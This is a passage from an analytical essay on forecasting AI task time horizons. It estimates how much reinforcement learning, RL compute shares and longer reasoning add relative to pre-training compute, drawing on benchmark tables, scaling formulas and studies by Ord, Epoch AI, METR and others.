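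The correction changes the horizon much less than it changes k, provided that k and the slope come from similar models. The horizon triples with both the uncorrected values (a k of 9 and a GPT slope of 0.509) and the corrected ones (a k of 58 and a slope of 0.27). But combining the corrected k with an elasticity of 0.454 makes the horizon 6 times as long. For a forecaster who uses 0.454, 2.8 is therefore a fairly cautious multiple, at least for tasks on which RL helps as much as it does on science questions.

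### From exam questions to long tasks

GPQA and the mathematics benchmarks consist of short questions with definite answers, unlike METR's longer software tasks. DeepSeek's paper has percentage scores on exam questions and on programming work for two pairs of models.

| Benchmark | GPT-4o | o1 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3 | 79.2 | 39.2 | 79.8 |
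| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 49.9 | 75.7 | 59.1 | 71.5 |
| Aider-Polyglot (code editing) | 16.0 | 61.7 | 49.6 | 53.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs in real software) | 38.8 | 48.9 | 42.0 | 49.2 |

On SWE-bench Verified, the closest of the four to METR's software tasks, both reasoning models gained much less than they did in mathematics. A smaller rise in score does not prove a smaller k, because pre-training may also raise that score slowly. But DeepSeek attributed R1's modest engineering results to having very little RL data for such tasks. A k measured on mathematics in early 2025 is probably too high for the software tasks of that time, but it could be too low for later models if their developers have trained them heavily on software.

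Comparing R1 with V3 also understates the gains for R1, because DeepSeek had already used R1-series models to teach V3 to reason in the last stage of V3's training (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024).

The other pairs involve guesswork too. OpenAI has not confirmed that o1 was trained from GPT-4o, and o3 may have started from the newer GPT-4.1. If the true base was better than the assumed one, k includes gains that did not come from RL. For Claude, Epoch AI had to assume that 3.7 Sonnet is 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training, because Anthropic called it an "upgraded version". All these gains also include the effect of longer thinking, which has to be accounted for separately.

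Reasoning models did no better than their counterparts on about a tenth of the benchmarks for which Epoch AI had such pairs. These included GeoBench, which involves working out where a photograph was taken, and a test of creative writing. On such tasks k is 1, and a forecast for them should leave RL out. On most of the other benchmarks, reasoning models scored more than 5 percentage points higher. But benchmarks tend to have answers that are easy to check, which favors RL, so the share of real work that RL doesn't improve is probably more than a tenth.

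Comparing o1 with GPT-4.5 gives a rough check on k using the horizons themselves. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) describes GPT-4.5 as perhaps the only model of its time with solidly ten times more effective compute. If that means ten times as much as GPT-4o, RL had to be worth a tenfold increase in compute for o1 to match GPT-4.5. METR measured horizons of 39 minutes for o1 and about 30 minutes for GPT-4.5, so k is somewhat higher, at 10 × (39/30)^(1/0.454), or about 18. An error of a factor of two in the ratio of the horizons could put k as low as 4 or as high as 80. The check therefore cannot confirm a k of 10, but it counts against the values near 1 that addition gives.

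If METR has measured both a reasoning model and its base, the forecaster can find the effect of RL from the ratio of their horizons, without estimating k. This ratio equals k^γ, but because it is measured directly, errors in γ or from exam questions don't affect it. Converting through k is useful for models that METR has not tested, and for comparing the gain from RL with the compute it used.

### How much RL compute developers use

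Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning with RL for 90 steps, with 64 problems per step and 8 attempts at each problem. If an attempt averages 10,000 tokens, the run generated 460 million tokens and used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. Nvidia used 140,000 H100-hours for the RL on Llama-Nemotron Ultra, which Epoch AI converts into about 10^23 FLOP by assuming that the chips ran at 30% of their top speed.

Two disclosures from 2026 come from smaller developers. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, break down the cost of Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists 763 chip-hours for the final RL run of a model for Indian languages. Before that run, the developers continued pre-training an existing model, and the main phase of this pre-training took about 25,000 chip-hours.

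| Model | RL compute | Compared with | RL as a share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-4-reasoning | About 4 × 10^19 FLOP | Pre-training FLOP | Under 0.01% |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | About 10^23 FLOP | 4 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B | Under 1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 147,000 chip-hours, including 5,000 for preparing data | 2,664,000 chip-hours of pre-training | 5.5% |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | 96,561 chip-hours, including preference training | 1,120,912 chip-hours for the base model | 8.6% |
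| Indian-language model | 763 chip-hours | About 25,000 chip-hours of continued pre-training | 3% |

The first two shares are measured in operations and the other three in chip time, so the two groups are not directly comparable. The last share would be far smaller if its total included the original model's pre-training. Phi-4-reasoning and Llama-Nemotron Ultra needed less RL because they had first been trained on other models' reasoning.

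Evidence on the leading companies is mostly indirect. The tenfold increase in compute from o1 to o3 comes from an OpenAI chart of AIME scores against compute. The compute axis most likely counts only RL, because the earliest version of o1 on the chart scored about 25% with about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute, and a model could hardly have scored that high with so little total training. Redwood Research guesses that o3's RL took about as much chip time as GPT-4's pre-training, which would put o1's RL at about a tenth of that.

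SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, described RL spending as generally small compared with pre-training spending. xAI's July 2025 chart for Grok 4 shows the two as equal. Simply adding equal amounts of RL and pre-training compute would give a k of 2 and a horizon only 1.4 times as long. If the bars represent chip time, even these figures are too high, because RL performs far fewer operations per hour.

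Estimates of RL compute also depend on which operations are counted. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) converts RL into the number of training tokens that would use the same compute, without measuring how much RL improves the model. Generating a token takes 2 operations per parameter, and an optional comparison with a reference copy of the model takes 2 more. If learning from the token takes the usual 6, an RL token takes as much compute as 1.3 tokens of ordinary training, or 1.7 with the comparison.

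Scoring the answers can add substantially to the compute used in RL. A program that checks a sum takes almost no compute, but some developers use another language model as the judge. Thomson 1's developers set aside 32 extra B200 chips for scoring throughout each RL stage (*Thomson*, 2026). *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) counts scoring separately from writing answers and updating the model, because leaving it out can misrepresent how the compute was used.

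Experiments add far more compute. Morrison and colleagues found that trial runs and other development work took 82% of all the chip time for Olmo 3, and 91% to 93% of the time spent on RL. Epoch AI likewise found that final training runs made up a minority of research compute spending at three companies. k should include only the final run's compute, because the pre-training figures in the fit also leave out experiments. But a forecast of what a company can afford has to include them.

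### Operations and chip time

The two measures of compute are connected by

FLOP = chip-hours × 3,600 × peak operations per second × utilization

where utilization is the fraction of the chip's top speed that the work achieves. Large pre-training runs typically reach 30% to 40%. RL falls far below that, mainly because the model has to write its answers one token at a time.

To write a token, a chip must read the model's parameters from memory. In one second, an H200 can perform about 10^15 operations but read only 4.8 × 10^12 bytes. At 16-bit precision, each parameter takes two bytes and needs two operations per token. A chip writing a single answer therefore spends nearly all its time reading and uses about 1/200 of its arithmetic capacity. Using its full capacity would require writing about 200 answers at once. In pre-training, the whole text is available from the start, so the chip can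 process thousands of tokens each time it reads the parameters.

Running more answers in parallel helps, but each long chain of thought takes up memory. Models like V3, which send each token through a small part of the network, need even more parallel answers, because each part processes only a fraction of the tokens.

RL also leaves some chips idle while they wait for others. In the RL for Olmo 3, one group of chips generated answers, which averaged over 10,000 tokens, and another group updated the model. The second group was idle about 75% of the time, waiting for answers, although the developers had worked hard to avoid delays. After the 32-billion-parameter model split into Think and Instruct versions, generating answers accounted for 87% of the energy used.

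By a rough calculation, RL for Olmo 3 32B Think used about 9% as much chip time as pre-training but only 0.3% to 0.4% as many operations. During RL, the chips updating the model processed 18.7 billion tokens, which took about 5 × 10^21 FLOP at 8 operations per parameter per token. Pre-training used about 1.05 million chip-hours, or 1.1 to 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP at 30% to 40% utilization. The estimated share of operations is somewhat too low if the model wrote answers that the updating chips never used.

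These numbers imply a utilization of 1% to 2% for the RL stage, and DeepSeek's figures for R1-Zero suggest something similar. Epoch AI's estimate of 10^23 FLOP for Llama-Nemotron Ultra assumes 30% utilization, so it may be more than ten times too high.

A forecaster who adds R to C should count operations, because the elasticity was fitted on FLOP. Chip time is a better measure of how much RL can still grow, because it shows how much of a company's hardware RL already uses. RL could take up half of a company's training hardware and still account for only a small share of its training FLOP.

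### Counting the gain once

A forecaster who uses k also has to remove RL's contribution from A, and the correction can be large.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate that A rises 3.5-fold each year, based on the growth of horizons between 2019 and 2025, a period that includes o1 and o3. If RL contributed a single tenfold gain over those six years, it accounts for a factor of about 1.5 a year, which leaves a factor of 2.4 a year for everything else.

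Suppose we use a model from before RL to forecast the horizon of a reasoning model two years later with the same pre-training compute. If A grows 2.4-fold a year and k is 10, effective compute rises 57-fold and the horizon becomes 6.3 times as long. If A grows 3.5-fold a year and k is still 10, the horizon becomes 8.9 times as long, which is about 40% too long.

Setting k to 1 and keeping the 3.5-fold growth also avoids the overlap, but the forecast then assumes that techniques as valuable as RL will keep arriving at the average pace of those six years. Using a separate k treats RL as a single event, so the forecaster has to justify any further gain.

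Another option is to take A from a measure that RL hardly affects. Redwood Research cites an Epoch AI estimate that the compute needed to reach a given loss on ordinary text has fallen about threefold a year. Redwood's own best guess for progress on useful tasks, including RL and better data, is 4.5-fold a year. The threefold figure is safer to combine with k, although it misses data improvements that help with tasks without lowering the loss.

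The two rates are hard to reconcile with a k of 10. They differ by a factor of 1.5 a year, or 2.25 over the two years that Redwood Research had in mind. That factor is supposed to cover all gains that don't appear in the loss. The 4.5-fold guess may be too low, and its author was open to much higher figures. Or a tenfold gain may be typical of mathematics and science questions but too high for the broader mix of tasks behind the guess. A forecaster who combines k with threefold growth in A should therefore also run the calculation with a k of 2 or 3, which lengthens the horizon by a factor of 1.4 to 1.6 instead of 2.8.

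## Testing whether more reinforcement learning pays at the same rate

A k of about 10 describes what the earliest reasoning models gained from RL. Developers have since used far more RL, so a forecaster also needs to know how k changes as RL compute, R, grows. A convenient form is

k = k₀(R/R₀)^δ

where k₀ and R₀ are the values for a known model such as o1. If δ is 1, ten times the RL is worth ten times the pre-training. If δ is 0, RL gave a one-time gain and more of it adds nothing. The horizon grows as R^(δγ), so a tenfold rise in RL multiplies it by 10^(δγ).

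### The o1 and o3 training curves

OpenAI announced o1 with a two-panel chart of accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition against compute on a logarithmic axis. One panel varies RL compute and the other varies inference compute. In October 2025, Ord compared the two slopes in *How Well Does RL Scale?*. A hundredfold increase in RL compute raised accuracy from about 33% to 66%, while the same increase in inference compute raised it from about 20% to 80%. Each tenfold increase therefore added about 16 percentage points for RL and 30 for inference.

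A later OpenAI chart, which uses another version of AIME, shows o1's accuracy over a thousandfold increase in RL and o3's over a further tenfold increase. Accuracy rises from about 26% to 88% over the whole range, or about 15 points per tenfold increase, so the return on RL had not visibly fallen by the time of o3.

Percentage points are an awkward unit because accuracy cannot pass 100% and gains shrink near the top. Log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), avoid this problem, and METR's fitted curve is a straight line when success is in log-odds and task length is on a log scale. The comparison still holds in log-odds, where the slope for RL is 0.49 times the inference slope on the first chart and 0.55 times on the second.

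### A tenfold increase in RL, counted two ways

Ord turns the slopes into an exchange rate with pre-training in three steps.

1. RL has half the slope of inference, so it needs twice as many powers of ten for the same gain. Raising AIME accuracy from 20% to 80% takes 100 times the inference or 10,000 times the RL.
2. Jones (2021), working on board games, and Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), at Epoch AI, both estimated that about 1,000 times the inference matches 100 times the training compute.
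3. A thousandfold increase in inference is three powers of ten, which correspond to six powers of ten in RL. So 100 times the pre-training matches about 1,000,000 times the RL.

Each GPT generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used roughly 100 times the pre-training compute of the one before, so by this estimate RL compute would have to grow a millionfold to match the gain from one generation. For Grok 4, which xAI trained on 200,000 chips, that would mean replacing every chip with five data centers of 200,000 chips each.

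If six powers of ten in RL compute have the same effect as two in pre-training compute, δ is 1/3. A tenfold increase in RL compute is then equivalent to multiplying pre-training compute by 10^(1/3), or about 2.15. With γ at 0.454, that makes the horizon about 1.4 times as long, so doubling the horizon through RL alone takes about 100 times the RL compute. Over the thousandfold increase that OpenAI's chart shows for o1, this rate gives a k of 10, which fits the earlier estimate. The match is partly luck, because the curve starts at 26%, when RL had probably already improved the model.

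The alternative is to count all FLOP equally, so that only the total C + R matters. Suppose RL already uses as much compute as pre-training, as xAI's chart for Grok 4 suggests. A tenfold increase in RL then raises the total from 2 units to 11, a factor of 5.5, and makes the horizon 5.5^0.454, or about 2.2, times as long. The size of this increase depends heavily on how much RL the model had before.

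| RL before the tenfold increase, as a share of pre-training compute | Growth in total compute | Horizon, counting all FLOP equally | Horizon at Ord's rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1.09 times | 1.04 times | 1.4 times |
| 15% | 2.2 times | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| 100% | 5.5 times | 2.2 times | 1.4 times |

Counting equally is the more pessimistic method when RL's share of training is below about 15%, and the more optimistic one above that. The table also shows why early increases in RL took little extra compute for their benefit. At Ord's rate each tenfold increase brings the same gain, but going from 1% to 10% of pre-training adds only 9% to total compute, while going from 100% to 1,000% multiplies it by 5.5. The October essay forecast one more tenfold increase after GPT-5 that would add little to total compute. A month later, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*,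 Ord allowed for a further tenfold or hundredfold increase.

Telling the two methods apart would require horizons for several checkpoints of one RL run, measured with the same task suite and the same limit on thinking, and known FLOP for both stages of training. Comparing two unrelated models would not be enough. Starting from equal shares, the methods predict horizons 1.4 and 2.2 times as long, and a single horizon is uncertain by about a factor of two. Checkpoints of one model share many of those errors, such as mistakes in the human times, so their ratio is more reliable. A hundredfold increase in RL would separate the predictions clearly, at 2.0 and 5.9 times, but few developers could afford it. Starting from a very small share of RL would cost less, and the methods disagree there too (1.04 and 1.4 times). OpenAI's curves cannot distinguish the methods because they show neither horizons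 nor absolute amounts of compute.

The nearest substitute is to compare o1 and o3, which METR measured at 39 and about 110 minutes on TH1. o3 had about ten times the RL and a horizon 2.8 times as long, the same gain that ten times the pre-training would give at γ = 0.454. Taken literally, this implies δ = 1. But o3 may have started from a better base model, and it had several months of other improvements. Ord's figure of 1.4 is also within the error bars. The comparison is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that RL is less effective on long tasks than on AIME.

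### How firm the slope is

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) calls the data on RL scaling "thin". The o1 chart has few points and no numbers on its compute axis, and scaling trends often depend on details that outsiders cannot see. Ord had already answered part of this objection by reproducing a version of the chart that marks relative compute. That version confirms the hundredfold range but adds no points.

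Ord's remaining support comes from charts of score against tokens, in which o1 needs about three times as many tokens as o3 to reach the same score, and o3 needs about three times as many as GPT-5. Comparing o1 with o3 provides a check because their RL compute differed by a known factor of about ten. The GPT-5 result fits the pattern only if GPT-5 used ten times as much RL compute as o3, and OpenAI has not published that number, so this comparison can't be used as a check.

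Epoch AI also expects the slope to have improved. While RL was a small part of training compute, OpenAI had little reason to use it efficiently, and developers have since found better algorithms and more varied tasks. In one published comparison, at much lower compute, a newer RL recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek's R1. If the slope for leading models doubled, ten times the RL compute would have the same effect as ten times the inference compute or 4.6 times the pre-training compute. The time horizon would then be 2.0 times as long, close to the factor of 2.2 obtained by counting all FLOP equally at Grok 4's reported shares.

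The exchange rate between inference and training is at least as uncertain, because both estimates behind it predate reasoning models. If 100 times the inference were equivalent to 100 times the training compute, a tenfold increase in RL would be equivalent to 3.2 times the pre-training compute and would make the horizon 1.7 times as long.

More fundamentally, an exchange rate between RL and inference measured on AIME may not apply to METR's tasks, because such a rate exists only for problems that a model can solve by thinking longer. Epoch AI agrees with Ord that inference is often the more efficient way to improve on such problems, but points out that RL also makes some tasks possible that no amount of inference would have solved before. It counts many of METR's tasks among them, and the exchange rate undervalues RL on those tasks. AIME problems also involve no tools and no environment that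 changes in response to mistakes, so a slope measured on AIME leaves out skills that long software tasks need, such as recovering from a failed command.

A δ between 1/3 and 2/3 covers Ord's rate and the improvements that Epoch AI considers plausible. In this range, each tenfold increase in RL makes the horizon 1.4 to 2.0 times as long. A forecaster should also run the calculation with δ = 1, because the horizons of o1 and o3 are consistent with that value.

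### Does performance level off?

Controlled experiments can show more of the curve than company charts, though at a smaller scale. The largest early set is by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They trained mainly a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems, held back 1,000 of these for testing, and fitted

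pass rate = p₀ + (P − p₀) / (1 + (R_mid/R)^b)

Here p₀ is the starting pass rate and P is the ceiling the run approaches. R_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and b sets how steeply the curve rises.

Performance did level off, with a fitted ceiling of 64.5% in the longest run, of 100,000 GPU-hours. The rise before that was also short. In runs of 16,000 GPU-hours, the best recipe had a b of about 2, so a tenfold increase in compute centered on R_mid takes the model from 9% to 91% of its eventual gain. The next tenfold increase adds only the last 9%. A run with one model and one set of problems shows nothing like the constant return over four powers of ten on OpenAI's charts.

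A leveling pass rate does not by itself contradict a power law for the horizon. METR's logistic curve can be rewritten as p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β). If the horizon h grows as R^(δγ), this becomes

p = 1 / (1 + (R_mid/R)^(βδγ))

which is the fitted form with p₀ = 0 and P = 1. So the pass rate on any fixed set of tasks must flatten as it nears 100%, even while the horizon keeps growing at a constant rate. A ceiling well below 100% is what breaks the power law. If the ceiling on eight-hour tasks is 40%, no amount of RL of that kind can bring the 50% horizon to eight hours.

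But the ceilings in these experiments could be raised. Khatri and colleagues raised one from 52% to 61% by using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer. Larger batches and a longer limit on answers (32,000 tokens instead of 14,000) also raised it. A much larger model, Llama 4 Scout, had a far higher ceiling and outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute. Companies change all of these things between models, so the smooth line from o1 to o3 may consist of several curves that would each have leveled off.

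Researchers are still studying why the gains from RL would level off. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes RL as changing how often a model chooses each of the strategies it already has. Across 16 answers per question, a Qwen model used an average of 3.24 distinct strategies before RL on mathematics and 2.66 after. If RL mostly works this way, its gains end once the model nearly always picks a good strategy. But about one answer in eight after RL used a strategy absent from the original model's 16 answers to the same question. Those strategies may have been new, or only rare before RL.

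### Predicting large runs from small ones

Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, and it closely matched the remaining 50,000. For Scout, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours remained accurate up to 45,000. Three repeats of one run gave ceilings within 1.5 percentage points of the average. Both extrapolations are good, but they reach only two to three times the compute used for the fit, and each predicts the later part of a run from the early part of the same run.

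The estimated ceiling depended heavily on the choice of curve. A saturating power law fitted to the same data from the longest run gave a ceiling of 100%. Leaving out more of the early data lowered this estimate to 74%, still well above the true level. The fits also work only for stable recipes. The baseline recipe broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours, and some methods that led at low compute fell behind at higher compute.

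Cheng, Huang and colleagues compared the same S-shaped curve with a log-linear one, in which each tenfold increase in RL adds the same number of points. Over the first 200 training steps, the two were often nearly indistinguishable. The researchers then extended two runs to 350 steps, almost twice the compute. The model trained on mathematics alone stayed closer to the log-linear curve, while the one trained on mathematics and code began to level off. Both curves predicted mathematics scores well but were less reliable for coding and planning. Readers of OpenAI's charts therefore can't tell from a straight line over the observed range whether the next tenfold increase in RL will add as many points.

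Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) claims that a much larger model's success on its training tasks rose linearly with the logarithm of RL steps, and that its accuracy on unseen tasks also grew smoothly. Meta gives no compute figures, so its chart supports the shape of the curve but not any particular value of δ.

The longest successful extrapolation comes from outside language models. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained small networks to play two video games, Starpilot and Craftax. They scored the agents with Elo ratings, as in chess, counting a win whenever one agent did better than another on the same level. Each tenfold increase in compute added 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax. On the usual Elo scale, this means an agent with ten times the compute does better on nearly 80% of levels.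 The Elo trend predicted performance at up to 100 times the compute, but extrapolating the average game score did not work.

Two features of that study matter for time horizons. Its Elo scores, like horizons, have no upper limit, which may make both easier to extrapolate than a pass rate. The researchers also enlarged the network as compute grew, which Khatri and colleagues did not do within a run. Even so, Zheng and colleagues found irregular stretches in Craftax and doubt that every RL environment has a scaling law.

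The gain from RL may depend on how much pre-training came before it. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* found that, for small models that learned to solve chess puzzles, each tenfold increase in RL added a roughly constant number of points, and that this number was larger for models with more pre-training. A mathematics model with a billion parameters showed the same pattern when the researchers applied RL to checkpoints pre-trained on 10 to 200 billion tokens.

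In H = a(A·k·C)^γ, by contrast, a tenfold increase in RL multiplies the horizon by the same factor whatever C is. If the chess result carries over, a δ estimated from o1 is too low for models with better pre-training. Part of the effect could come from measuring gains in points, though, since weak models near the bottom of an S-shaped curve gain few points even when their log-odds improve as fast as those of stronger models.

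### The supply of checkable tasks

Pre-training can run short of text, but a model can learn something from almost any good text at any stage. An RL task helps only while the model sometimes succeeds at it and sometimes fails. Common algorithms compare each attempt's reward with the average for the same problem, so the model learns nothing when every attempt gets the same reward.

A set of attempts at a problem is wasted if they all fail or all succeed. With 16 attempts per problem, a model that succeeds 1% of the time will fail all of them in 85% of cases. At a success rate of 50%, a wasted set is very rare, but at 90%, all 16 attempts succeed in 19% of cases. As the model improves, its problems therefore go from too hard to useful to too easy. Khatri and colleagues permanently dropped problems once the model solved them at least 90% of the time, which raised the ceiling. They had no new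 problems to replace the dropped ones, so more compute meant more passes over the same set. One pass took about 1,500 GPU-hours, so a run of 16,000 GPU-hours made roughly ten passes.

More attempts at each problem can help up to a point. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) used about 120,000 GPU-hours to test how best to divide a compute budget between problems, attempts and training steps. The best number of attempts per problem rose with the budget and then levelled off, and 2,048 attempts did no better than 512. On hard problems, where the original model succeeded in at most about 6% of attempts, large numbers of attempts mainly served to find the rare successes. The researchers argue that saturation should be expected when the model and the set of problems are fixed.

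Developers therefore have to keep adding harder tasks to stop the return on RL from falling. Longer horizons require tasks that would take a person hours and whose results a program can check. Meta appears to be adding such tasks for programming. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2*, quotes the company as saying it scaled up training compute on coding tasks "while expanding training environment diversity".

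An estimate of δ from successive models counts gains that came partly from better tasks as returns to RL compute, just as the line through the GPT models counted gains from better algorithms as returns to compute. The estimate is suitable for a forecast only if the supply of tasks keeps growing with compute. If the supply falls behind, δ will drop toward the near-zero returns at the end of Khatri and colleagues' runs.

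### One reward for a long attempt

In pre-training, every token of text is a separate test of the model's prediction. In RL, the model may write 10,000 tokens and then learn only whether the result was right. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, and less if the outcome was predictable:

information = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Learning whether an attempt succeeded provides one bit of information at a success rate p of 50%, and an average of 0.08 bits at 1%. Spread over 10,000 tokens, one bit is 0.0001 bits per token. Ord estimates that RL receives less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as next-token prediction.

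A small amount of information can still have a large effect. DeepSeek's R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts during RL. At one bit each, the rewards for correct answers came to less than a megabyte, but they helped raise the model's AIME accuracy fivefold. Every bit of reward is about whether the model solved the problem, while much of the information in ordinary text concerns names, facts and turns of phrase.

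Low information per operation can explain a shallow slope only if RL becomes less informative as it proceeds. If each RL operation always taught a ten-thousandth as much as a pre-training operation, the RL curve would shift by four powers of ten on the compute axis but keep the same slope. Longer tasks can make RL less informative, because an attempt with ten times as many tokens still produces only one right-or-wrong result.

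A simple model suggests how large the effect might be. Let the horizon grow as the number of attempts to the power g, and let the length of each attempt grow in proportion to the horizon. RL compute is then proportional to attempts × H, which gives

H ∝ R^(g/(1 + g))

At Ord's rate, where g is 0.15, a tenfold increase in RL multiplies the horizon by 1.35 instead of 1.42. If RL would otherwise lengthen the horizon at the same rate as pre-training, with g at 0.454, the factor falls from 2.8 to 2.1. Developers can recover some of the loss by rewarding partial progress, for example with tests at several stages of a programming task, but someone also has to write those tests.

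## Separating better training from longer thinking

Reasoning models are trained with RL and also write far more tokens while they work. The curve of horizon against training compute comes from models that did little thinking, and it has no term for tokens, so k also includes the gain from longer thinking. That gain would vanish if the model had to answer briefly.

Adding the missing term shows how large the error can be. Let T be the number of tokens a model writes on a task of a given length, relative to the models in the fit, and let η be the elasticity of the horizon with respect to T:

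H = a(A·k·C)^γ · T^η

A forecaster who leaves out T gets k·T^(η/γ) instead of k. If η is 0.15 (an invented value), γ is 0.454 and the reasoning model produces 30 times as many tokens, the estimate of k is about three times the true value.

The inflated k still gives the right horizon for that model at that length of thinking. It becomes a problem when the forecaster projects it forward, because thinking and training have different limits. As Ord points out in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, a developer pays for training once but pays for tokens every time somebody uses the model.

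### Two ways to split the same gain

Epoch AI and Ord both tried to separate the effects of better training and longer thinking by comparing the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They used the same benchmark data. Claude 3.7 Sonnet suits this comparison because it can run with extended thinking off or limited to a set amount.

Epoch AI calculated k for the step from 3.5 to 3.7 with thinking off, and again for three versions with thinking on. Dividing k with thinking on by k with thinking off gives the part due to thinking. Training and thinking contributed about equally on a logarithmic scale, so a total k of 10 would be a factor of about 3.2 from training multiplied by about 3.2 from thinking.

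Epoch AI noticed that the half assigned to training in this split includes some longer thinking. Even with extended thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and turning it on multiplies the tokens by another 10 to 20. Larger thinking budgets also tended to give a larger k, so thinking's share depends on the budget.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of tokens. To correct for the extra tokens, Ord extended this line back to the number of tokens that Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes and measured how far the older model falls below it. That gap is the gain from RL at equal length, and the rest of the improvement comes from writing more tokens.

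| Benchmark | Gain from RL at equal length | Gain from longer thinking | Thinking's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH level 5 (competition mathematics) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The longest chains of thought had up to 30 times as many tokens as the older model's answers on MATH, and more than 10 times as many on GPQA.

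Much of the disagreement with Epoch AI comes from the tokens that Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes with thinking off. If the MATH score rises linearly with the logarithm of tokens, a twofold to threefold increase in tokens accounts for 6 to 9 of the 28 points. Epoch AI's method in effect credits those points to training. Doing so raises training's share from 18% to between 34% and 44%. Units may explain some of the remaining disagreement, since Epoch AI compares multiples of compute and Ord compares percentage points.

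A straight line fits badly when scores are near 0% or 100%. On AIME, where this matters most, Ord also tried S-shaped curves, and the gain from RL was still much smaller than the gain from longer thinking. But the comparison uses only one pair of models. If Anthropic also improved the base model between them, the true gain from RL is smaller than Ord's figures.

A deeper problem with both splits is that neither includes Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 30 times its usual number of tokens. Suppose a base model scores 40% with a short token budget and 42% with a long one, while its RL-trained version scores 46% and 74% with the same budgets. If RL is added first, it adds 6 points and longer thinking adds 28. If longer thinking is added first, it adds 2 points and RL adds 32. Both calculations are correct, because most of the gain requires RL and longer thinking together. Ord accepts this dependence and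 says RL teaches the model to use long chains of thought productively.

### GPT-4o and GPT-5 on METR's tasks

A chart in METR's report on GPT-5 comes close to providing the missing comparison for METR's own tasks. It plots the 50% horizon of several models against the money spent on each task. Ord writes in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that every model's curve eventually flattens, while the human line keeps rising because an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much in wages as a one-hour task.

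Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, has used the chart to argue that extra thinking cannot replace better training on long tasks. GPT-4o's horizon levels off at around ten minutes, however many tokens it gets, while GPT-5's passes two hours. GPT-5 may even be slightly more expensive than GPT-4o on ten-minute tasks, but GPT-4o could not match it on two-hour tasks at any practical cost. An exchange rate between thinking and training taken from short exam questions therefore overstates how well thinking substitutes for training on METR's suite.

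The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* similarly reports that larger models gain more from each token on harder and longer tasks, while smaller models gain more on easier ones.

GPT-5's tokens still matter under this argument. By Ord's reading of the chart, GPT-5 costs about $13 per hour of human work on 45-minute tasks and $120 per hour on two-hour tasks, or roughly $10 and $240 per task. With $10 to spend per task, GPT-5 would thus have a horizon of 45 minutes, 4.5 times GPT-4o's ten minutes. Spending about 25 times as much lengthens the horizon by a further factor of 2.7, to two hours. On a log scale, GPT-5 achieves 60% of the rise from ten minutes to two hours at $10 per task, and the other 40% requires the additional spending.

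METR seems to have estimated its prices for the OpenAI models, so both dollar amounts may be too high, but a wrong price per token would not change the ratio between them. The 60% is not a measure of RL, because GPT-5 still thinks on a $10 budget and differs from GPT-4o in more than its RL.

Later reasoning models also improved in ways that longer thinking does not explain. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested three generations each of Anthropic's Opus and OpenAI's GPT models with the same scaffold and the same large budgets. Newer models could solve more tasks on all six benchmarks in the analysis, which included a separate set of cyber tests. They solved tasks more consistently on five benchmarks and used fewer tokens on four, with no clear change in token use on the other two.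 Longer thinking alone cannot produce that combination. The oldest model in the study, o3, is already a reasoning model, so the results do not cover the original step from ordinary models to reasoning models.

### Longer tasks or more effort per task

Long tasks take more tokens partly because they involve more work. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026) therefore measures spending on AI as a fraction of what a human would cost for the same task. If a task twice as long takes twice as many tokens, the fraction stays the same, and such progress can continue without making AI labor less competitive. If the fraction rises, the gain comes from spending more per unit of work, which stops being economical once the AI costs more than a person.

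The human engineers on METR's chart cost at least $120 an hour. At that rate, GPT-5's spending rises from about 11% of the human cost on 45-minute tasks to about 100% on two-hour tasks. This 25-fold increase in spending combines a factor of 2.7 from longer tasks with a factor of 9 from extra effort.

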